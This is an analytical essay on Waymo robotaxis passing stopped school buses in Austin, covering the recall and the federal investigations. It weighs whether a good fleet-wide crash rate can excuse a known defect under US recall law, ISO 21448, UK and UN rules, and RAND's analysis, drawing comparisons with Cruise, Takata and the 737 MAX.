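Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company safety committee approved a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

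### Austin's request and Waymo's answer

Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on 5 November that it had updated the software to resolve the problem. The district replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that it had recorded 19 violations since the school year began, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. In one violation, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

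The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined. It disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk, according to a statement by the district's police chief quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to stop operating during those hours, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

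The five violations after the letter are weaker evidence against the hotfix than they seem. The latest took place on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and some cars were still waiting for the update then. The violations do show that Waymo reassured the district too early. Clearer evidence against the hotfix came by 1 December, when the district told CBS News that Waymo had received a 20th citation, this one after the installation was complete.

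Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Axios reported that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, began the announcement by saying that Waymo had "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers". He added that high standards also meant recognising when the cars should behave better. Waymo had used the same figure when local reporters asked about the violations.

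Twelve times fewer is a reduction of 92%, and it is a more relevant average than one for all crashes, since the people at risk beside a school bus are pedestrians. But most of the miles used to calculate it were driven before the faulty release. That release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles, before Waymo finished replacing it. Human drivers would have injured about six pedestrians over that distance. If one in 100 such injuries happens beside a stopped school bus, even a fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers around school buses would have had a better than even chance of injuring nobody there. Waymo's pedestrian record could hardly have revealed this failure, so it can't show that the failure was harmless.

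### Violations after the recall

The district tried to help Waymo fix the problem. In early December it provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours of tests. Two or three more violations followed, according to Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The total number of violations was 24 by mid-January 2026.

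The violation of 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. Shortly before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop. Four human drivers passed the bus while the Waymo was stopped. During the stop, the car asked Waymo's remote assistance staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A fifth human driver followed it.

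Here the software had stopped the car correctly, and a person gave it the wrong answer. An update that keeps the car from moving on by itself would not prevent this. Waymo could reduce the risk by changing when the car requests help, what the worker sees, or what the car does after a "No" that conflicts with its sensor data.

Koopman suspects that Waymo's explanation covered only part of the problem. He points out that in many of the videos the cars never visibly stopped or slowed down, although the recall report describes cars that were stopping or had stopped and then moved on. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect behind its recall, all from between 25 September and 14 November, while the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some violations may not have led to citations, but the gap also fits Koopman's suspicion.

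The hotfix may still have helped. From 20 November to 12 January, the district recorded five violations. If school was in session for about five of those weeks, the earlier average of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight. But even at that rate, five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the Austin counts don't show whether the hotfix worked.

### Where the federal investigations stand

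On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query on 2,895 cars to examine whether the completed recall fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified took place after Waymo had finished installing its fix. NHTSA will also examine what caused these later incidents. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but the agency has not concluded that the fix failed.

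Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. If NHTSA counted all 19 early Austin violations, it must know of at least 20 after the fix, far more than the five the district had recorded by mid-January. NHTSA may have counted fewer than 19, since its summary lists only eight citations from Austin.

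Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that doesn't mean the cars now fail more often. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the later incidents could have happened at any time over the following year, as the fleet grew. To compare the two periods, we would need to know how many school buses the cars met in each.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but violations can go uncited when no camera or police officer catches them. The first event in Waymo's chronology led to no citation, and Waymo found it only through its monitoring.

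The NTSB is still investigating the January event and similar ones in Austin, and has not determined a probable cause. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* puts the expected wait for a final report at 12 to 24 months. The NTSB is also looking at other unusual failures in the city, including Waymo cars that drove past lowered railway crossing arms and one that drove the wrong way on a university campus, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Each of these failures adds only a small amount to the fleet's average.

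### A careful driver in the same situation

Koopman rejects the idea that a good average can make up for passing school buses. He argues that a robotaxi should behave at least as safely in any specific situation as a careful and competent human driver would. ("Careful and competent" is also a legal standard in Britain.) If it can't do this where a reasonable driver would easily cope, he thinks it should not be operating there. He compares Waymo's defence to that of a motorist who contests a ticket by saying they have passed dozens of school buses without hitting a child.

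The criterion compares drivers within one situation, so a company can't offset failures at school buses with good results at intersections. It also replaces the average driver with a careful and competent one. Average drivers pass stopped school buses quite often, as the video from 12 January shows, but a careful and competent driver almost never does. Waymo could therefore be better than the average Austin driver around school buses and still not meet Koopman's criterion.

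No fleet could pass the test if it applied to every conceivable situation. Anyone can define a situation so narrowly that a fleet has met it once and failed, such as a school bus on one particular street on a clear Monday morning. Even for broader situations, by the rule of three, a company needs thousands of encounters to show a low failure rate. Koopman partly avoids this problem by limiting the test to clear-cut situations and saying that he doesn't expect perfection. The test works best for known failures. A company that knows its cars pass stopped school buses doesn't need a complete list of traffic situations to see that they fall short in this one.

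### Are Waymo's cars worse than Austin's drivers?

Koopman also argues that Waymo does worse than ordinary drivers. Austin's cameras had caught Waymo's fleet of about 200 cars there 24 times, or 12 violations per 100 cars. The district had issued more than 7,000 citations in total, in an area with roughly 700,000 residents and about two cars per household. Koopman estimates that rate at about 1 per 100 cars, so Waymo's looks 12 times worse.

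The counts for the two groups are comparable because the same cameras on the district's 519 buses recorded both. But dividing those counts by the number of vehicles ignores how far each one drives. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 cars imply that each Waymo drove about 1,000 miles a week, while an average American car covers a little over 200. A robotaxi therefore has four or five times as many chances to meet a school bus.

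Over the roughly 21 weeks from the start of the school year to mid-January, 200 Waymo cars would have driven about 4.2 million miles. If Austin's drivers have about 700,000 cars, they would have driven about 3.3 billion miles.

| | Waymo | Austin's human drivers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught on camera | 24 | about 7,000 | |
| Per 100 cars | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Per million miles | 5.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
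| Per encounter with a stopped bus | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Counting citations per mile instead of per car removes most of Waymo's disadvantage. Someone who drives an average amount would still get a citation about every 15 years at Waymo's rate, compared with about every 40 years at the human rate.

Comparing violations per mile could favour either side, though, because miles don't measure how often cars meet stopped school buses. Robotaxis drive late into the evening, when no school buses are running, so they may meet fewer per mile than people do. But people drive many of their miles on freeways and in outlying areas, where cars seldom meet a stopped school bus. Waymo accounted for about 0.34% of the violations but only 0.13% of the miles. To be no worse than human drivers, its cars would have to meet stopped buses 2.7 times as often per mile as other cars do. People's freeway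 miles could explain part of that difference, but probably not all.

In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. That count is the right denominator for a failure rate in this situation. Waymo's answer is not public, but Peña said in a statement on 23 January 2026 that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country and were "superior to human drivers" around school buses (quoted in Education Week, 2026).

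If "thousands" meant 3,000 encounters a week, the cars would have had about 27,000 during the nine weeks when the faulty release was in wide use, and 19 violations would be about one in 1,400. The true failure rate was higher, because this calculation divides the violations in one city by the encounters in all cities. "Encounters" could also include buses that were moving, or parked with no children nearby.

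Waymo had already said in December that its updated software did better than people in these situations. That could be true. Four human drivers passed the bus on 12 January while the Waymo stood still, and nobody knows what share of drivers stop. But Waymo gave no failure rate for its cars or for people. It could produce good evidence quickly, because its cars encounter school buses often. At 3,000 encounters a week, one week without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars fail less than once in 1,000 encounters.

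Koopman also concludes that human drivers are more trainable than Waymo's cars, based on Pickford's statement that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second one. The figure doesn't support this. If only about 1% of drivers get a citation in a semester, then around 99% of those cited would avoid a second one by luck alone, even if the fine taught them nothing.

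### One failure in every car

A more basic problem is that the per-vehicle comparison treats Waymo's 200 cars as 200 drivers, some of them careless, when they are closer to one driver in 200 places. In the school-bus recall, Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,067 vehicles had the defect. Its estimate was also 100% for the 3,791 vehicles recalled over flooded roads and for those in the freeway recall.

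Police can fine careless human drivers or take away their licences. A fine for the incident in which the car passed a bus makes a difference only if it leads the company to change the software in every car.

The number of failures also grows with the fleet. Claims Journal cites reports that Waymo plans to increase its fleet about fivefold, to 20,000 cars. If the new cars drove as much as the old ones in similar places, an unrepaired failure would happen about five times as often each week, but the crash rate per mile would stay the same, so a company that tracked only the rate would miss the increase.

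Because the cars share their software, one release can also introduce the same failure in all of them, however many miles they have driven. An experienced human driver is very unlikely to suddenly start making mistakes around school buses.

### Cruise and children

In 2023, Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company, faced a similar conflict between its average safety record and a particular risk. It claimed that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions over their first million driverless miles. That November, The Intercept reported on internal safety documents in which staff warned that the cars might not take extra care around children. After running simulations, staff could not rule out that a driverless car would have hit a child.

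Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority and that none of its cars had hit a child on the road. It estimated the risk at one potential collision with a child every 300 million miles and said a software update had since lowered that risk.

This estimate was a better answer than the overall collision rate because it addressed the risk in question. But Cruise's cars had driven only a few million miles without a driver, and confirming a rate of one in 300 million miles on the road would take about 900 million miles without hitting a child. The estimate therefore depended on Cruise's models and on the same simulations that had raised the concern.

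### Keeping the cars away from the situation

A company that knows about a failure can also keep its cars out of the situation until it has a fix, which engineers call restricting the operating domain. Waymo did this twice in 2026.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove in anyway. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company began restricting its cars' access to faster roads that day at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather-related controls and map changes. Waymo decided on a recall four days later and was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report on 6 May.

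Waymo also restricted freeway driving after its cars entered construction zones, but the chronology in its recall report shows that a restriction can end too soon. Waymo first limited freeway driving after the six events in Phoenix in April, then lifted the limits once it had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to freeway closures. After the seven Bay Area events on 18 May, it restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes.

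| Failure | Known events before Waymo decided on a recall | Restriction while Waymo worked on a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | At least 20 violations in Austin | None during school-bus hours |
| Driving into flooded roads | One described in the recall report | Faster roads at risk of flooding, from the same day |
| Entering freeway construction zones | Six in April, seven on 18 May | Freeway driving, after each group of events |

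The school-bus failure had the longest record of violations and put children at risk, but it was the one for which Waymo refused the restriction local officials wanted. Cost may explain some of the difference. Flood-prone roads are a small part of Waymo's business, and its cars can often replace a freeway trip with a slower one on surface streets. Austin asked Waymo to shut down for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours.

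A shutdown on that scale could also lead to more injuries. In Austin, Waymo's cars have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.25 for human drivers. If a third of Waymo's driving there, or about 67,000 miles a week, fell within those hours and human drivers would have replaced all of it, the shutdown would have led to about 0.18 extra injury crashes a week, or one every five or six weeks. Waymo's cars were passing about 1.5 buses a week, so the shutdown would have reduced the number of people hurt only if more than about one in eight of those violations injured someone. None of the recorded violations injured anyone.

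That calculation supports Waymo's refusal, but it counts a bruise from a rear-end collision the same as a child being run over. If only serious injuries count, the threshold falls to about one violation in 120. Two dozen violations without an injury can't rule out a risk that high. Human drivers also wouldn't have driven all of these trips, since some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home.

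Waymo also had options much narrower than a shutdown. Koopman suggests avoiding bus stops around their scheduled times, staying off known bus routes, or putting safety drivers back in the cars during those hours. School districts publish their stops and times, and Austin's has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. He also suggests having the cars treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off, whatever its lights are doing. If the software had followed that rule strictly, the car on 12 January would not have needed a remote worker's answer about the signals.

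These measures would lead to far fewer extra injury crashes than the shutdown. If avoiding bus stops removed 1% of the driving in those hours and human drivers replaced all of it, there would be about one extra injury crash in ten years. Most of the affected cars would take another street or wait for the bus to leave, so the actual increase would be smaller.

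## Do law and safety standards let a good average excuse a known defect?

American recall law has no rule that lets a company offset a dangerous defect against a good overall safety record. The test is whether the defect itself creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Some technical standards and British law allow more use of averages, but generally in combination with other requirements.

### The American test for a defect

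Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle has a safety-related defect. The act defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents" and, separately, against unreasonable risk of death or injury when accidents happen. Courts worked out much of what this means in 1970s cases about General Motors (GM) vehicles.

GM fitted a type of wheel to about 200,000 pickup trucks. Some of the wheels collapsed, and GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (the Wheels decision), Judge Leventhal (1975) held that a vehicle is defective when it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Failures caused by misuse also count if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse.

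A significant number of failures can be a very small share of the parts installed. The government had sworn statements from owners about 436 wheel failures, and its statistician projected 1,503. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2% of the 810,000 wheels GM had installed. The court accepted this as evidence of a significant number of failures, but sent the case back so that GM could try to prove that gross overloading had caused them.

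Leventhal also explained that Congress chose the word "unreasonable" to call for a "commonsense" balance between safety benefits and economic cost, so manufacturers don't have to build parts that never fail. That balance compares the benefit of preventing a failure with the cost of preventing it, and doesn't count lives that the rest of the vehicle might save.

Two years later, the same federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, considered a defect that had caused almost no injuries. In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as Pitman Arms, a steering part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs could break, leaving the driver unable to steer. GM argued that the part broke only during parking and other slow manoeuvres. Its expert predicted about 250 more failures over the cars' remaining life, with two injuries and less than a 1% chance of a death.

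The trial judge ruled for GM, noting that the cars had travelled about 24 billion miles without a documented injury or death from this defect. If nobody was hurt in those miles, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of one injury per 8 billion miles. The rate of reported injuries of all kinds on American roads is about 6,000 times that bound.

GM still lost on appeal. The majority held that three undisputed facts were enough to show an unreasonable risk: GM had sold six times as many replacement parts for these cars as for cars from adjacent years, the part had failed while people were driving, and drivers lost control when it failed.

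Leventhal, dissenting in part, argued that GM should have the chance to prove that the failures were harmless, but thought its evidence was far too weak. The company's accident estimate relied on 64 confirmed complaints, two of which involved accidents, although sales of replacement parts suggested thousands of failures. GM had not collected data on what happened in the rest, so the lack of injury reports did not mean that nobody had been injured.

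The dissent also distinguished isolated flaws, which are part of the ordinary risk of driving, from a systematic defect in a whole class of cars. It treated a systematic defect in a vital part as presumptively an unreasonable risk. The distinction matters for automated cars because a software defect is usually present in every vehicle.

### NHTSA's guidance on automated cars

NHTSA (2016) applied these principles to self-driving cars and their software in its guidance on automated safety technologies. It quoted Leventhal's passage about systematic defects without mentioning that the passage came from a partial dissent. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows how the agency understands its powers.

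When engineers know the cause of a hazard in software, NHTSA considers the software defective even if it has never failed on the road. To assess the harm the defect could cause, the agency considers the hazard's likelihood, frequency and severity, the system involved, the cause, and "other relevant factors". If the hazard is substantial, the agency may give less weight to a low frequency.

NHTSA took the strongest version of this principle from a case about carburetors that could start engine fires. The court considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonably large, whether or not anyone had been hurt yet and even if the expected number of failures was falling.

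This leaves little room to excuse a known defect by citing the fleet's crash rate. If a car sometimes drives into an active construction zone, its success at intersections doesn't make that hazard less likely or less severe. The number of miles between those failures still matters, because it measures how often that particular hazard occurs.

The law is less clear on whether human drivers can serve as the benchmark. Courts have compared a part's failure rate with that of similar parts in other vehicles. A company could argue that human drivers are the right comparison for software that drives, and that its cars make a particular mistake less often than people do. The GM cases don't settle that question, because they involved wheels and steering parts, which don't replace the driver.

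### Where overall benefit can still matter

NHTSA left some room to consider a technology's overall benefits. In its 2016 summary, the agency says those benefits and its legal duties will guide it, and the summary's list of relevant factors is open-ended. NHTSA also has discretion over which problems to investigate and how urgently to act. When it closed its first Tesla investigation in 2017, it reported a fall in crashes but did not give this as its reason for finding no defect.

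The Takata air bag recall shows that a safety device's overall benefit can affect what happens before a repair without removing the manufacturer's duty to make one. Frontal air bags save more than 2,000 lives a year in the United States. Some Takata inflators could explode and spray metal fragments, and they have killed more than two dozen people in the country. Air bags as a whole did more good than harm, but manufacturers still had to replace tens of millions of Takata inflators.

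While owners waited for parts, NHTSA generally advised them not to disconnect the air bags, because most would still work properly in a crash. NHTSA based this advice partly on the average, but it made an exception for groups of inflators whose risk was too high, telling people not to drive those cars at all.

### Known scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when every component works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. A typical case is a camera system that can't distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

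The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Check that the system still handles it | Improve the system or restrict its use, then assess the remaining risk |
| Unknown | Little direct concern | Search for it through testing, simulation and monitoring |

The aim is to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. When a new failure occurs in the fleet on the road, the scenario that led to it moves from unknown to known. The company then has to evaluate it and decide whether to change the software, limit where the cars drive or take some other measure.

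ISO 21448 doesn't require a company to eliminate every known hazardous scenario. It accepts the system's response to a triggering condition if the remaining risk meets criteria the company set in advance, and if no known scenario creates an unreasonable risk for specific road users. A company can use an average to meet the first condition, but the second prevents it from excusing a concentrated risk by averaging it over all the miles its fleet drives.

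Children who ride school buses are an example of specific road users. They cross the same streets twice a day, so a failure at bus stops exposes them to a risk that most people in the city never face. But ISO 21448 gives no number for an unreasonable risk, and companies have considerable freedom to choose their criteria. A company that follows the standard must give a reason for accepting a known failure, but another engineer could reasonably reject that reason.

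### Three rules for accepting risk

Companies and regulators can choose among several rules for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Positive risk balance, the rule closest to the argument from a fleet's crash rate, requires an automated system to cause less harm overall than human drivers do.

In 2017, the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving popularized the rule that licensing automated systems is not justified unless they promise at least to reduce harm compared with human driving. That makes a net reduction in harm necessary, but not necessarily sufficient. The commission also said that if harm is reduced overall, technologically unavoidable residual risks need not prevent the introduction of automated driving. This exception doesn't cover a bug that a company can fix, because such a bug is avoidable.

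Later ISO documents adopted the term. ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report on automated driving, treats positive risk balance as an expectation that automated cars will cause fewer crashes on average. It also sets a second goal, avoiding unreasonable risk, so a company that cites only the average addresses just one of the two. ISO/TS 5083 replaced the report in 2025.

A second rule, from British workplace safety law, requires a company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk in place only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The test deliberately favours safety, so a measure can be mandatory even if its burden somewhat exceeds its expected benefit.

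Under this rule, a company that could prevent a further injury cheaply has to do so, however much safer its vehicles are than human drivers. But the rule can allow a failure that a human driver would never make, if the risk is tiny and fixing the failure would be extremely expensive.

The third rule, in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, compares the car with a careful and competent human driver. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the government must write safety principles that aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as such a driver, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these cars. The second aim resembles a positive risk balance. The first is more demanding, because the UK government (2022) considers a careful and competent driver safer than the average one.

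### The rules at a school bus stop

Waymo's failure to wait for stopped school buses in Austin shows how far these rules can diverge. Its roughly 200 cars there drove about 200,000 miles a week. At the rates Waymo reports for Austin, human drivers would have had about 0.65 injury crashes a week over that distance, and Waymo about 0.10. Waymo's cars also illegally passed about 1.5 stopped school buses a week.

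The fleet's margin was 0.55 injury crashes a week, so it would have kept a positive risk balance even if more than one in three of those violations had injured someone. No violation is known to have injured anyone, so Waymo passes this test easily. However, a fleet that injured a child every two weeks would also pass. Counting only serious injuries would shrink the margin, but safer driving elsewhere could still offset injuries at bus stops.

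The reasonably-practicable rule clearly requires Waymo to repair the software. Until then, Waymo would probably also have to send cars around bus stops, since this would cost little and cause almost no additional crashes. It would have a better case for refusing the much longer shutdown the school district wanted, because that could have led to more injuries.

Waymo's cars could pass or fail the careful-and-competent rule depending on whether the comparison covers all driving or each situation. Across all driving, they might do better than careful drivers, although nobody has measured careful drivers' crash rate. Koopman's criterion compares them in each situation, and Waymo's cars fail at a stopped school bus, where a careful driver almost always waits.

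| Rule | May the service continue? | May cars keep driving near stopped school buses before the repair? | Must the company repair the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defect test | Recall law doesn't automatically stop it | Recall law doesn't automatically stop them | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
| Positive risk balance, used alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| As far as reasonably practicable | Yes | Probably not, since avoiding them is cheap | Yes |
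| Careful and competent, across all driving | Probably | Probably | Not necessarily |
| Careful and competent, in each situation | Yes, elsewhere | No | Yes, before returning to the situation |

The rules would differ in another way for a failure that humans share. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, and even a careful human driver couldn't have stopped in time. The careful-and-competent rule would accept that collision, but the reasonably-practicable rule would still require a cheap software change if it would make the car slow down earlier.

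### The rules now being written

The UK is still deciding how to apply its standard. The government consulted on ten draft safety principles from 17 June to 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It will use the principles to help decide which cars to authorise. They will also guide a yearly evaluation of each fleet's performance, and the full regulatory framework should be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

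The draft suggests that a good average won't be enough. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* has separate sections on careful and competent behaviours and on safety outcomes. One of the draft's principles is that cars should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, Britain's official rules for road users. Britain doesn't require drivers to stop for school buses as American states do, but a car that regularly ignored red lights would violate this principle even if it rarely crashed. The act allows "an acceptably low risk" of traffic offences, so a single violation wouldn't necessarily disqualify a car.

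United Nations rules, which many countries outside the United States apply, use a similar benchmark. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems and defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. That definition alone could allow good performance in one situation to offset bad performance in another, but the regulation also forbids the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and a known failure is foreseeable almost by definition.

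A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems would extend this approach beyond lane keeping. It combines the careful-and-competent benchmark with a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring after the cars enter service. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June.

The United States has no comparable federal standard for how well an automated car must drive. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a defect. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would accept more oversight, including independent assessments of their safety processes. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. Neither proposal would allow a fleet's low crash rate to excuse a known defect.

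### The 737 MAX estimate

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once applied fleet-wide calculations to a known and deadly failure. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive about how pilots should respond, but the directive did not mention MCAS, according to FlightGlobal.

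On 3 December, the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people (House Transportation Committee, *Final Committee Report*). The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the exact figures as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths. The FAA requires at least a directive when the predicted number of crashes exceeds 0.02, so the estimate was 770 times that threshold.

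The estimate already took the directive to pilots into account, assuming that 99 out of 100 would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. The directive came almost four weeks before the estimate, although The Columbian suggests that the estimate prompted it. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, said that the agency made the estimate to help decide how quickly Boeing should have to fix MCAS. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

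The House Transportation Committee described the prediction as one fatal crash every two years. That average overstates the short-term risk the FAA would have seen, because only a small part of the expected fleet was flying. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would mean one per 9,400 aircraft-years. The actual fleet had grown to 387 by March 2019. At that rate, a fleet of 387 flying for the seven months until July would have about a 2% chance of a crash, or about 5% if the 15.4 crashes were spread over a fleet averaging 2,400 aircraft.

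By this rough calculation, waiting could have looked reasonable to someone who trusted the estimate. On 10 March 2019, little more than three months after the FAA completed the estimate, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same kind of failure. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March. Boeing later said its own analysis had agreed with the FAA's and both had followed the established process.

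The FAA's method suited a known failure better than an overall crash rate would have, because it estimated the harm from MCAS itself, so safe flights in other conditions couldn't hide the danger. But the estimate depended heavily on how many pilots the FAA assumed would fail to respond correctly. If it had assumed 10 in 100 instead of 1, the estimate would have been about 154 crashes, with a 20% to 40% chance of one before July.

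Some evidence suggested that the assumption was too optimistic. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared that result with the FAA. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that for a different analysis, FAA pilots had given widely varying estimates of how often crews would respond incorrectly, and he settled on 1 in 100.

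Congress later ordered an independent review of the FAA's method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) notes that the method's results guide corrective action, but that only the head of the FAA can ground an aircraft. The reviewers recommended that the agency account for uncertainty in its inputs and measure how crews actually respond to failures. The FAA refused to discuss its 2018 estimate with them.

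## Is it right to accept a known failure if fewer people are hurt overall?

The best argument for tolerating failures in automated cars is that people die while everyone waits for better cars. About 108 people a day died on American roads in 2024, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate how much harm waiting would do.

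### RAND's 500 futures

Kalra and Groves compared three rules for when consumers could start using automated cars. The most permissive required the cars to be 10% safer than the average human driver, and the stricter ones required 75% or 90%. Their model calculates road deaths year by year, with and without automated cars. If the cars don't change how much people travel, the lives saved in a given year are roughly

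deaths expected without automated cars × share of miles they drive × how much safer they are

Users of the model in Kalra and Groves (2017), *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, have to supply inputs such as the growth of travel, the future safety of ordinary cars, how fast automated cars spread and improve, and whether owners can upgrade older ones. Because the model does not predict any of these, Kalra and Groves ran it for 500 different futures.

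Over about the first 15 years, the 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all the futures. Over 30 years or more, it did so in all of them, often by more than half a million lives, according to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017).

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and drive 80% of American miles by 2060. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then reach 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

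### What the result depends on

In a simplified version of these two futures, 37,000 people a year would die without automated cars, and adoption and safety both improve in a straight line. Introducing the cars early then saves about 780,000 lives by 2070, and waiting saves about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumes that travel grows, but the ratio between them is almost the same as in RAND's version.

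Only about 7% of the lives saved by early introduction are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. If the cars stayed 10% safer than human drivers, they would save about 89,000 lives by 2070, far fewer than waiting would. To save as many lives as waiting, the early cars would have to average 45% safer than human drivers over all the miles they drive until 2070. The case for a 10% threshold therefore depends mostly on a prediction that the cars will get much safer after they go on sale.

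Kalra and Groves expect this because automated cars learn from driving, and more cars on more kinds of road gather experience faster. Kalra compares them to new human drivers, who also need time on the road to become good. Waiting could work about as well as introducing the cars early only if they improved rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves consider implausible.

Waymo's record is some evidence against them on this point. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have. Waymo achieved this with a few thousand cars in a handful of cities, not tens of millions of privately owned cars on every kind of road, and nobody has yet shown a comparable reduction in deaths. But a company can evidently get well past 10% before most people have ridden in one of its cars.

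Introducing self-driving cars early could also backfire. Groves told Transport Topics, in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, that if the public wasn't ready for the first deaths, the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". Kalra thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. A death from a failure the company already knew about seems especially likely to provoke a backlash, so someone who accepts RAND's argument has a reason to fix known failures quickly.

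(Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, when the study came out, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless cars. RAND says that this had no influence on the report.)

### Does the argument reach a known failure?

RAND compared introducing automated cars with holding them back. A company that knows of a failure can also keep its service running and restrict the operating domain while it repairs the fault. The RAND result supports accepting the failure only if the repair or the restriction would delay the whole rollout.

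In the simplified calculation, delaying everything by one year leads to about 27,000 more deaths by 2070. But when Waymo took its cars off the freeways in May 2026, the rest of its service continued, and the cars were returning to freeways within about six weeks.

The learning argument is also weaker for known failures. Kalra says cars improve by encountering "all sorts of weird scenarios", and driving in traffic is a good way to find failures that nobody has thought of. Once engineers find a failure, they can reproduce it on a test track, in simulation, or with a safety driver in the car.

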